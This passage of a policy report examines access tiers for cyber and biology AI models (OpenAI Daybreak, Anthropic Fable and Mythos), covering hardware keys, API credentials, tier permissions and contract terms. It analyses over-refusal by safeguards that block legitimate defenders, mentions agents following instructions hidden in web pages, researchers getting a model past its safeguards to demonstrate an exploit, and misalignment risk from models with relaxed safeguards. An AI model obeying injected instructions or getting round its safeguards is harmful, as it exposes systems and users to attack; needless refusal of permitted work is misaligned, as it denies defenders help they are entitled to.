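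The signature shows that the user has the right private key, but not where that key is stored. A program imitating a hardware key could also produce a valid signature. Passkey responses include a flag indicating whether the key can sync to other devices, but such a program could set it falsely.

Attestation deals with this problem. During registration, the device sends a statement of its make and model, signed with a key that the manufacturer installed. The site checks the signature and decides whether to accept that model. This proves what kind of device is being used, but not who is using it.

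NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* warns that few consumer products support attestation, and that requiring it would probably push the public towards weaker methods such as codes sent by text. This matters less for a small group with access to dangerous capabilities. If someone in that group has no suitable device, the developer can give them the standard model rather than let them use a weaker sign-in method to reach the restricted one.

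### OpenAI's rules for individual Daybreak users

From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual members of Daybreak, its cyber programme, to turn on Advanced Account Security if they used its most capable and permissive cyber models. A software passkey was enough for this. OpenAI then decided to require a hardware key as well. Biometric Update reported a deadline of 1 September, which also appeared on OpenAI's help page in August, but the current version of the page gives existing users until 1 October.

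Users need a paid plan and two sign-in methods, including one that works across devices. At least one method must be a hardware key that meets three conditions:

- The exact model has current certification under FIDO2, the industry standard for passkeys.
- Its private key cannot be copied, synced or backed up.
- It provides attestation when the user registers it.

Some FIDO2 keys still don't qualify. OpenAI currently rejects two TrustKey models, the T110 and T120.

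OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes a setting that turns off passwords, codes sent by text or email, and account recovery by email. This is necessary because a thief will use the weakest method that still works. The setting also shortens sessions and emails the user about new logins.

The second sign-in method may still be a weak point. It can be a synced passkey, and users may keep other passkeys for signing in. If one of these also gives access to Daybreak, a thief who takes over the user's cloud account can sign in without the hardware key, and the account effectively only meets AAL2. Using two hardware keys would prevent this, but OpenAI only allows this setup and does not require it.

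A user who turns off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key on the account, can lose Daybreak approval but keeps their ChatGPT account and chats. To regain approval, they must fix their security setup and repeat the identity check, and OpenAI may still refuse. Repeating the check is reasonable, because OpenAI can't be sure who controlled the account while its protection was off.

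Organisations follow a different procedure from individuals. In April, OpenAI said they could instead attest that their single sign-on, which lets staff reach many services with one company login, was phishing-resistant. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* now requires organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use the higher tier, Daybreak Red. This lets an employer remove a departing employee's access in one place. But OpenAI has to rely on the security of the employer's sign-in, even though Red allows more dangerous work than the individual tier.

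### Lost keys and account recovery

Suppose a Daybreak user has registered one hardware key and a passkey on their phone, then loses the hardware key. They can still sign in with the phone. NIST advises treating a lost key as stolen and requires the site to disable it promptly. But if the user removes their only qualifying key, they may lose Daybreak approval and have to prove their identity again, so they have a reason to leave the lost key active until a replacement arrives. Registering a spare hardware key in advance avoids this problem.

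A user who loses every sign-in method needs one of the single-use recovery keys that OpenAI provides during setup. OpenAI unlocks the account 48 hours after the user enters a valid key. If a thief has found the key, this delay gives the real owner time to notice, provided that a warning reaches them. An honest user also has to wait two days, possibly while someone is attacking the systems the user is supposed to defend. Starting recovery does not by itself end Daybreak approval.

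Someone who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently, because OpenAI's support staff cannot reset the password or add a new sign-in method. This restriction prevents criminals from taking over accounts by tricking support staff, a method Privacy Guides describes as common. The locked-out user may also have trouble replacing the account, because OpenAI lets each individual verify only one.

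Another way to recover an account, which NIST recommends for sites that have already checked a user's identity, is to repeat part of that check. OpenAI could offer this to Daybreak users, whose documents it has already checked. Attackers could then try to steal accounts with forged documents and fake video, but a long wait before access is restored and notices to every address on file would reduce that risk.

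### Lent and sold accounts

Sign-in methods protect an account only if its holder wants to keep other people out. NIST points out that a determined user can share any of them, and that some passkey services encourage sharing as a safer alternative to sharing passwords. Employers can prevent some sharing by managing staff devices so that synced passkeys stay on approved ones, but a developer can't manage the general public's devices.

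A hardware key makes lending an account less convenient, since the borrower needs either the key or someone to sign in for them each time a session ends. It doesn't stop an account holder from signing in and entering requests for a paying customer. Developers can ban this in their terms, but the sign-in will look normal.

### Programs and agents

A program that runs unattended, such as an overnight code scanner, has nobody there to touch a hardware key, so it usually sends an API key, a long secret string, with each request. Like a password, an API key works for anyone who has it, and it may never expire. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in code or logs by mistake.

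OpenAI limits what each API key can do by tying it to a project, a section of the customer's account with its own settings. Only an owner of the customer's API organisation can turn on Daybreak for a project, and the default project cannot have it. A key leaked from a project without Daybreak, such as one that runs a customer chatbot, does not give access to it.

According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a customer can also list up to 50 internet addresses or ranges from which its programs may connect. OpenAI then rejects requests from anywhere else, even with a valid key. It requires an allowlist by default for API access to GPT-6 Cyber, one of its specialised models. An allowlist suits a server with a fixed address better than a laptop that moves between networks. A project's own list replaces the organisation's list, so a carelessly broad project list can undo the organisation's stricter limits.

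A third approach, workload identity federation, avoids permanent keys. The company's cloud provider or identity system gives the program a short-lived signed statement identifying it. The program sends this statement to the AI developer, which checks the signature and the customer's rules, then returns a temporary token. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* limits tokens to one hour. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* lets customers set a limit between one minute and 24 hours, and the setup wizard suggests ten minutes. By default, Anthropic refuses to exchange the same identity statement twice if it carries a unique number.

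Anthropic warns that this feature is only as secure as the system that signs the statements. Old API keys can also weaken security. According to *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), when Anthropic made the feature generally available in June 2026, it let customers keep using API keys while they moved their programs over one at a time. If a program's settings contain both kinds of credential, Anthropic's software uses the API key first. A company might therefore think it has finished switching while its programs still rely on a permanent secret.

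#### The person behind an agent's request

An AI agent can send hundreds of requests after a person gives it one task. These requests often come from a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and has no human login. The developer can see which program sent a request, but if fifteen employees can give that program tasks, the developer can't tell which of them assigned this one. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends a separate identity for each application. This lets the developer distinguish a code scanner from a billing tool, but it doesn't show which employee assigned the task.

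OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also act under the identity of a named user. The developer can then investigate that user, though someone else may be responsible. A colleague could have changed the task, or the agent could have followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. One Codex rule can let several programs act as the same user, which makes their requests harder to tell apart.

The customer can more easily tell than the developer who asked for what. It could record the employee behind each task and attach a reference number to the agent's requests, so that the developer could ask about a suspicious one later. For the most dangerous actions, the agent could wait until an employee approves with a hardware key. But people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. NIST no longer accepts one method of approving sign-ins by phone, partly because attackers had sent so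 many requests that users might approve one just to make them stop.

### One stolen API key

Suppose a company that makes infusion pumps uses Daybreak to look for flaws in its own software. An engineer there accidentally publishes an API key in a public code repository, and a thief copies it. The engineer signs in with a hardware key, but that doesn't stop the thief, because a request made with an API key doesn't require signing in.

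If the key belongs to the default project, the thief can use OpenAI's models at the company's expense, but with standard safeguards. If it belongs to the Daybreak project, the thief also has to name an approved model and include the right Daybreak setting in the request. OpenAI's public help page explains how to do both, so these requirements would not delay a competent thief for long.

An address allowlist would block the thief's requests from home, but not requests sent by someone who had broken into one of the company's servers and was working from there.

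Without an allowlist, the key works until someone notices the leak. If that happens at 9:00 on Monday, the thief has had 63 hours to use it. If the engineer had published a temporary token instead, it would have expired within an hour. However, a thief with access to the server that requests the tokens could keep getting new ones.

Once the company finds the leak, OpenAI advises it to delete the key, contact Support and look for unfamiliar activity. If the company has given each product its own key, it can see which requests to examine and which programs need a new key. It should delete the stolen key before setting up an allowlist, because an allowlist can take 15 minutes to take effect.

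### Lockout, cost and availability

Hardware keys cost money, and a careful user buys two. OpenAI offers a discounted pair made by Yubico, but only to eligible users in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. People elsewhere can buy another qualifying key, though the certification and attestation rules limit which ones they can use. A volunteer who maintains important open-source software in a country with no local supplier may have to pay import costs and wait for delivery. A developer could avoid this by sending two keys to each approved volunteer.

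The requirement seems justified for accounts that can be used to produce working exploits. One fake page can collect passwords and codes from thousands of people, but a thief has to steal hardware keys one at a time. OpenAI is right to leave Advanced Account Security optional for ordinary chat accounts, where permanent lockouts could easily do more harm than the thefts it would prevent.

Short-lived credentials for programs burden people less, because there is no device to buy or lose. The customer needs an identity system and some time to set it up, but most organisations with access to the strongest cyber models probably already have one. Developers could reasonably require short-lived credentials for those models and stop accepting permanent API keys.

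## Deciding what each access tier allows

OpenAI and Anthropic both sort approved customers into a few tiers with set permissions. OpenAI keeps its specialised cyber models for its highest tier, while Anthropic gives every verified security user the same models and varies the safeguards.

### Models, safeguards and tools

A higher tier can include a different model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to be better at specialised security work and less likely to refuse. Only customers in OpenAI's top cyber tier can use GPT-5.6-Cyber.

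A developer can also relax the safeguards on a model that everyone uses. Some safeguards are classifiers, which the developer can turn off for one customer. Others are refusals the model learned in training, which remain when the classifiers are off. OpenAI found that Sol without its classifiers still refused to help with penetration tests of live systems, which is partly why it trained the Cyber version.

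Finally, a tier can limit tools and usage. A model that runs commands on its own for hours can do more damage than one that only answers questions. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers who use its coding agent, Codex, to choose a mode in which an automated reviewer checks risky actions before they run, but does not require it. Anthropic limits how many people at an organisation can use its two higher cyber tiers. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose the special access until the number of users is back within the limit.

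Neither company publishes a limit on how many exploits a customer may produce. Anthropic limits how much of a weekly subscription allowance customers can use on Mythos models, but the same limit covers Fable, so it is probably meant to ration computing power.

### How a request reaches a tier

OpenAI customers approved for an access tier must still turn it on. In the API, the customer turns on Daybreak for a project and then specifies the tier in each request. Requests that don't specify it get standard safeguards. In the Codex app, the user turns on a switch that is off by default.

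An analyst can therefore work under ordinary safeguards for most of the day and relax them only when a task requires it. This also reduces the risk from the model itself. OpenAI warns in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that models with reduced safeguards can cause harm through misalignment (pursuing aims nobody intended) as well as misuse.

OpenAI's screening system can let a request through, block it, slow it down or send it to a weaker model. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse. Anthropic's usual fallback from Fable to an Opus model is more helpful than a refusal, since Opus can do most harmless tasks. But the user gets a weaker answer to a question that may have needed Fable.

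### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a specialised model for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). On 10 August it created two tiers under the Daybreak name.

Blue is the starting point for most defenders and covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Individuals, companies and governments can apply. Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research. Only organisations can apply for it, although OpenAI says it may make exceptions for some individuals. The table shows the safeguards on each model.

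| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard | Standard, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard | Standard | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
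| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber is in effect a third tier within Red. OpenAI approves organisations for it separately and verifies their security setup first. Customers that have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

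OpenAI compared the tiers on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, so Blue approval makes almost no difference for this kind of work. In Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue should help more with routine defensive work, but OpenAI published no similar figures for that.

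In one example, OpenAI asked models for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that can keep a browser signed in. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester might need this program to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief would word the request the same way. Red therefore relies heavily on OpenAI approving the right customers, and OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

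The Cyber model is sometimes less skilled than Sol, the model it came from. Sol did better at finding and reporting flaws, perhaps because the Cyber model sometimes wrote shorter reports. Sol with Blue access also did best on a standard test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. The benefit of Red access is therefore fewer refusals at least as much as greater ability, and anyone who defeated Sol's refusals would have a model that is very good at writing exploits.

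OpenAI's ban on cyber abuse applies in every tier. It covers breaking into or disrupting systems with malicious intent, without permission, or beyond the permission given. Models can still refuse requests from Red customers, but they usually can't verify that, for example, a hospital has agreed to a test. The ban therefore depends partly on refusals and partly on customers following it themselves.

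### Anthropic's Fable, Mythos and verified users

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

All three tiers of the cyber programme include Mythos. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, and triaging and validating flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, exploit development and imitation of real attackers. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and for research into the most severe techniques.

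A customer's tier depends on the work it does, not on its importance. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, because a power company repairing its own network doesn't need to practise attacking it. Even within an organisation that qualifies for all three tiers, Anthropic recommends reserving Specialized Access for people whose work is still blocked in the Red Team tier. Customers on Anthropic's Team plan can't restrict access this way, because approval covers every user, including any who do no security work.

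No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose, but this rule doesn't stop people who hide their purpose.

In one respect, Defense Access gives independent researchers more than OpenAI's Blue does. They can use the newest Mythos model with relaxed safeguards, while individuals with Blue cannot get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra or any of the 6.1 and 6.2 models.

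### Separate tiers for biology

Approval for cyber work does not relax Anthropic's biology safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and building a more precise filter first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

A precise filter is hard to build because medical research can involve dangerous material. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. After an update on 7 August, Fable answered many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical care, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

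Professional researchers can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up with the US government. The program offers Mythos with safeguards adapted to research and development. While enrolling the first participants, Anthropic said that other biology and chemistry researchers would remain limited to Opus-class models.

OpenAI also has a biology tier, set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Vetted organisations can use OpenAI's general models for the research described in their applications, and that research must fit their mission. They have to apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable biology model. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes less restricted access for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

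### Drawing the line between attack and defence

For an unverified user, the developer has little to go on except the request. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, other malware, and sabotage of power, water or medical devices
- **High-risk dual use:** penetration testing, exploit development, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss
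- **Low-risk dual use:** scanning publicly accessible systems, and finding flaws that other tools can already find
- **Benign:** repairing known flaws, debugging, analysing logs, and taking malware apart to see how it works

Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block everything in the first two categories. They also blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

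Anthropic's main criterion for the prohibited category is whether attackers gain far more than defenders do. This works well for ransomware but less well for evading antivirus software. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evasion, since companies need to test whether their security systems would detect an intruder who is trying to hide.

The criterion for finding flaws is what other models can do. Anthropic would rate tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, as serious if it had happened before the flaw's disclosure in December 2021. It would give the same result no severity today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This criterion avoids blocking help that attackers can easily get elsewhere, but it is hard to apply because the classifier must judge a request before the model has searched the code, when nobody knows how obscure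 the flaw will be.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the public model may now find software flaws but not develop exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing and scans of compiled programs still go to Opus. The rule on compiled programs may serve as a rough test of ownership, since a program's maker has its source code and an outsider often does not. It is a poor test for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too.

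### One known flaw in each tier

Suppose the hospital testing firm from earlier sections learns that a client's infusion-pump server has a publicly known flaw. An analyst might ask the model to explain the flaw and help install the patch. The analyst might then want to confirm the flaw on an isolated copy of the server, or use the flaw to enter the hospital's live network during an authorised test.

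The table gives the likely results, based on the companies' descriptions of their tiers. Classifiers make mistakes, so an individual request could turn out differently.

| Access | Explain and patch | Confirm on a copy | Enter the live network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no approval | Answered | May be blocked | Refused |
| Daybreak Blue | Answered | Usually answered | Almost always refused |
| Daybreak Red, with a Cyber model | Answered | Answered | Usually answered |
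| Claude Fable, no approval | Answered | Passed to Opus if it needs an exploit | Passed to Opus, which may refuse |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Answered | Answered | Blocked |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Answered | Answered | Answered, though the firm would not need this tier |

The patch is available to everyone, which is sensible because installing it protects the hospital and doesn't help an attacker. The middle request is harder to classify. Code that proves the flaw exists on a copy of the server might also work on the original, so the developer has to trust the analyst to run it only on the copy. No tier would allow a request for code to stop the pumps while patients were using them.

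Anthropic would also need to separately approve the firm's work for clients. OpenAI would allow the firm to test the hospital's systems if the hospital gave explicit permission.

### How much legitimate work gets blocked

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the share of legitimate security requests that its safeguards block. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates, but gives no figure.

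The closest figure to a false-positive rate is Anthropic's statement that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions included a fallback to Opus. This figure covers all users and counts correct fallbacks as well as mistaken ones, though a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief called it a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The practitioner's team saw significantly more blocks in its own tests. Terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly listed security flaw, frequently triggered the fallback.

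Both observations could be accurate. Suppose that security staff run 60 of 1,000 sessions, and that a fallback occurs in 40 of those 60 and in 10 of the other 940. The overall rate would be 5%, but security staff would be interrupted in two-thirds of their sessions. An average over all users is therefore a poor measure of how often defenders are interrupted.

Anthropic has also reported changes in how often its safeguards intervene:

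- On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. It gave no rate.
- In August, Anthropic's tests found about 85% fewer biology fallbacks after the update.
- With Fable 5.1, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

These percentages have no published baseline. If the old safeguards wrongly interrupted half of a defender's sessions, a 60% cut would leave one session in five interrupted, but if they interrupted one in a hundred, hardly anyone would notice the change. The cyber figure also reflects both better filtering and a change in the rules, because Anthropic had begun to allow searches for flaws that it used to block.

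The June change shows how caution can burden users without hindering attackers much. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic then found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained the new classifier, accepting more false alarms in order to block the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases.

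Benchmarks indirectly measure how much safeguards limit a model's usefulness. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The models differ only in their safeguards, so these probably account for most of the gap. Some of the lost tasks may be ones Anthropic intends to block, and the benchmark's mix of tasks may not resemble a defender's usual work.

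OpenAI's completion rates don't measure mistakes either, because the company has not said how many of the test requests a legitimate defender would make. A better measure would start with a sample of requests from verified customers. Independent reviewers would decide which requests each customer's tier should allow, and the developer would publish the share of these that it blocked in each tier. It could also publish the share of forbidden requests that got through, since a developer can always reduce wrongful blocks by weakening the filter.

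### Research proposals

The three cyber tiers in *Asymmetry by Design*, described in the first section, resemble the companies' own. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, apply controlled access to AI tools for biology. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal from September 2026, covers every kind of AI system and would have independent public bodies set the tiers.

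MAIAM's first tier is for learning and contains deliberately limited models that anyone could download anonymously. The second is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. The third contains frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use. Access would depend on legitimate need, the organisation's ability to act responsibly, its technical safeguards and the possible consequences of misuse.

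An evaluator would give each system a tier from 1 to 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). The highest score decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

For example, an AI school tutor might score 1 for purpose and 2 for capability. If it could act for long periods without supervision, it might score 3 for autonomy, which would put the system in tier 3. A developer could not get a powerful system into a lower tier by calling it educational.

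MAIAM also limits how widely a developer may share a system. Breadth of access, X, runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone) and must satisfy X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). The limit B falls as capability (C), autonomy (A) or possible consequences (D) increase, and rises with demonstrated safety (S). It reaches zero at a maximum capability, C_max, and nobody should build or deploy a system above that level, even for vetted users.

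The ceiling is meant to mark the point beyond which people could no longer keep effective control. MAIAM gives no value for C_max and no formula for B, so two regulators could apply it to the same model and reach different answers.

The access tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic have no such ceiling, although both companies set capability thresholds in separate safety frameworks. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing. Astra is now in the Daybreak table, and customers without approval can use it with standard safeguards. OpenAI evidently treated that threshold as a reason to wait and prepare. MAIAM's ceiling, by contrast, would rule out deployment altogether, though it concerns loss of control rather than hacking.

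MAIAM would also be hard to reconcile with Fable. If evaluators scored the model without its classifiers, its capability would put it in tier 3, and the public could not use it. Demonstrated safety can ease the conditions within a tier but cannot move a model to a lower tier than its capability requires. The rule is cautious, since classifiers can fail, but it would deny an accountant a useful model because it can also write exploits.

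### Large firms and independent researchers

MAIAM acknowledges that restricting frontier access concentrates capability among fewer users. In cybersecurity, many people who find flaws work alone or in small firms, and the current tiers give them less access than large companies get. The Stack described OpenAI's August cyber model as available only to "those in the inner circle".

The restriction on individual applicants matters most for exploit development. A software maker may doubt that a reported flaw is dangerous until the researcher demonstrates an attack. An employee of a large security company can develop one in Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team tier, but an independent researcher cannot apply to either as an individual. Anthropic's tier also requires an enterprise or API account, company-managed devices and background checks, which are harder for someone working alone to arrange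 than for a bank.

A researcher who has set up a company might qualify without employing two certified testers if the company is named in a recent credit for discovering a flaw. The company would still have to meet the security requirements.

Developers have some justification for treating organisations differently from individuals, because an employer can supervise its staff and has more to lose if one of them misuses the model. This justifies asking individuals for more evidence, such as a record of responsibly reported flaws, but it hardly justifies excluding them whatever their record.

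Both companies have tried to spread the benefits beyond the customers they admit. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in usage credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, alongside the Mythos code scans and partnerships with security companies described earlier. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a similar partner programme that lets companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their services.

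These measures will probably help a hospital or a volunteer maintainer who mainly needs a list of flaws and working patches. They do less for independent researchers, who need to query the model and follow unexpected leads. Selling the results through established security companies may strengthen those companies' position. More credits are also of little use to a researcher whose requests the model refuses.

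## What customers and cloud resellers must do

A developer can usually see which account is using a restricted model but not which person, so it relies on the customer to keep unauthorized people from using it. The laws described earlier don't require customers to do this. Developers require it by contract instead, and a customer that builds a product on the model has to control its own users.

### OpenAI's participant addendum

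Organisations that join Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber programme, accept a participant addendum on top of their main contract. The terms below date from August 2026 and come from the Albanian edition of OpenAI's application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, which gives the addendum in English. OpenAI had renamed the form by late November and may have changed the terms too.

The customer guarantees that its application is correct "in all respects" and must report any material change. The employee who signs promises only that the answers are correct to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. A mistake could therefore put the customer in breach even if the employee was careful.

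Customers may give access only to their own staff, and only for authorised defensive work. The activities OpenAI forbids include evading detection and moving between machines inside a network, which penetration testers routinely do. OpenAI makes an exception for authorised testing that does not enable real-world harm. Whether a request breaks the rules can therefore depend on a permission letter that OpenAI has not seen.

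The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need for it, and is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and API keys. It must not give these credentials to outsiders, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the model's capabilities in any other way. If it reasonably suspects misuse, including by its own employees, it must notify OpenAI immediately, though the addendum gives no deadline in hours.

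OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. It can also demand more documents or impose new conditions. Its main contract, the May 2025 version of the Services Agreement, gives it narrower power to suspend a customer: if the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules, or there is a security emergency. OpenAI must then make reasonable efforts to give notice and to restore access promptly once the customer has fixed the problem. A wider power to act quickly is reasonable for a model that can write exploits, because a thief could use any notice period to finish an attack, but that doesn't justify denying a refund to a customer who did nothing wrong.

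Finally, the customer must indemnify OpenAI, which means covering what OpenAI owes other people because someone used the approved credentials in breach of the addendum. The addendum also lifts the usual limits on the customer's liability. The Services Agreement caps each side's liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, but that cap already excludes indemnities. The main effect of lifting the limits is therefore to remove the cap on the customer's liability for OpenAI's own losses.

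Suppose a customer paid $120,000 last year, and a thief uses its API key to break into a hospital. The hospital wins $3 million from OpenAI, which also spends $500,000 on its own investigation. Under the Services Agreement alone, the customer would probably owe the $3 million and at most $120,000 of OpenAI's costs, unless it had been grossly negligent. With the addendum, it could owe the full $3.5 million. OpenAI's liability to the customer remains capped. A small firm could not pay such a sum, so OpenAI's protection depends on the firm's insurance. The clause still gives customers a strong reason to keep their keys secure.

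### Stricter terms for government work

Government work has its own approval, Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved users may use this access only for defensive work that supports an approved government mission, a government system or infrastructure that the government has validated as protected. The terms forbid offensive operations, so an agency could not use it to break into a foreign network, even if its legal mandate allowed that.

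Contractors may use the access only for the approved government work. A company that defends a ministry's network could not use that access on its own office network or to develop a product, and would need ordinary Daybreak approval for the office network. Government bodies need not accept the indemnity if the law prohibits it. OpenAI's general contract for US agencies, offered through the reseller Carahsoft, also provides a partial refund if OpenAI discontinues a service they have paid for.

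### A security company with 200 employees

Marlpit, a hypothetical company, makes firewalls and tests other companies' networks. Of its 200 employees, 12 defend its own systems, 18 check its firewalls' code and 40 test clients' networks.

According to OpenAI, an application for Daybreak must come from an owner of the company's ChatGPT workspace or API organisation. At Marlpit, that owner applies for Blue, the lower tier, and describes the company's planned defensive work. The identity company Persona then emails Marlpit's contact to check the business, and OpenAI decides whether Marlpit is suitable. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval.

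Once Marlpit has approval, the workspace owner leaves Daybreak off by default and creates a role that gives access to the 30 people who defend Marlpit's systems or check its code. The owner of the API organisation turns Daybreak on for one project, used by a program that scans the firewall's code every night. Turning off either setting leaves the other on.

Until recently, Marlpit would have needed a separate workspace, because under the June 2026 rules in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, customers were supposed to use the whole workspace only for internal security work.

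OpenAI recommends starting with a small task, such as scanning one code repository, and naming in advance who will run it and who will review the results. Before that, Marlpit can send a harmless request to check that its access works.

The 40 testers are a harder case. OpenAI lets customers use Daybreak on systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but its onboarding guide allows access only for internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". A hospital's own staff could clearly test its network, but an outside firm it hires may not be allowed to, even with the hospital's written permission. Marlpit and the hospital testers from earlier sections should therefore get OpenAI's agreement first.

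#### Records

The addendum does not list any records that customers must keep, but Marlpit could hardly meet its obligations without these:

- its application, with the name of someone responsible for keeping each answer up to date
- who has access, why they need it and who approved it
- which program uses each API key
- written permission to test any system that belongs to someone else, with its limits and end date
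- which employee assigned each task to the model
- suspected misuse, and when Marlpit reported it to OpenAI

These records would also help if OpenAI asked for more evidence before letting Marlpit continue. They need protection, because a log of the model's findings lists Marlpit's unrepaired flaws.

#### When an employee leaves

If one of the 18 engineers resigns, an owner or administrator can remove the engineer from the workspace, according to OpenAI. If Marlpit manages its members through SCIM, a standard for copying changes from a company's staff directory to other services, it has to make the change in the directory instead.

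Removing the engineer's account may not be enough. An API key belongs to a project, so if the engineer copied the nightly scan's key, it could still work after the account is gone. Marlpit should replace every key the engineer could have seen. If the application named the engineer as a contact, Marlpit should also tell OpenAI who has taken over.

An engineer who moves to the sales department must also lose access, because they no longer have a valid need for it. Companies probably overlook transfers more often than departures, because an employee who changes departments doesn't hand in a laptop.

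#### When a client asks for access

If a bank that has hired Marlpit asks for a login to run scans itself, Marlpit has to refuse. The bank can apply to OpenAI in its own name, or Marlpit can apply to join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which is for companies that want to use the models on behalf of clients.

OpenAI offers partners two arrangements. In a managed service, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the client gets the results. In a product integration, the partner builds limited functions into its software, and the client sees selected output. ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program* confirms that direct access to the model stays with the partner. According to Pipeline, a partner can carry out penetration tests, respond to incidents or help with repairs, depending on the contract.

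Marlpit might not get in, because applying guarantees neither a place nor access to a model. The partnerships CyberScoop reported in August were with 16 major security vendors. One of them, Check Point, planned to start with tightly controlled defensive uses and add others once it had validated its protections against misuse, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cyber Program with New Tools*.

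### Models sold through a cloud company

Many businesses get their models through a cloud company they already use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers models from many developers through its Bedrock service. The seller is sometimes the developer and sometimes AWS, which affects how much control the developer keeps.

Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Customers accept Anthropic's terms and must cooperate with its reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the model. Anthropic can suspend them if it reasonably believes they or their users have broken its rules. Customers may build products on the model but may not resell the service itself without Anthropic's approval.

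AWS is the seller for Mistral's models. It may give Mistral information about customers' accounts and usage, but only for business analytics and support, and it may not share the content of their requests. Mistral might therefore learn that a customer's usage had jumped without being able to see why. The terms do not give Mistral its own right to suspend a customer.

AWS began offering OpenAI's models on Bedrock in April 2026 as a limited preview (*Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026). Customers still need OpenAI's approval to use Daybreak through Bedrock. They may also get older models, because the two that OpenAI lists for Daybreak on Bedrock are from the GPT-5.6 family, while direct customers can use GPT-6 models.

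AWS's service terms let it ask customers for information to verify that they are keeping to their agreement. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or the rules, it can give the customer two business days to remove it. If the customer doesn't, AWS can block the content, or suspend the service if it can't block the content. In some cases, such as illegal content, AWS can act without notice.

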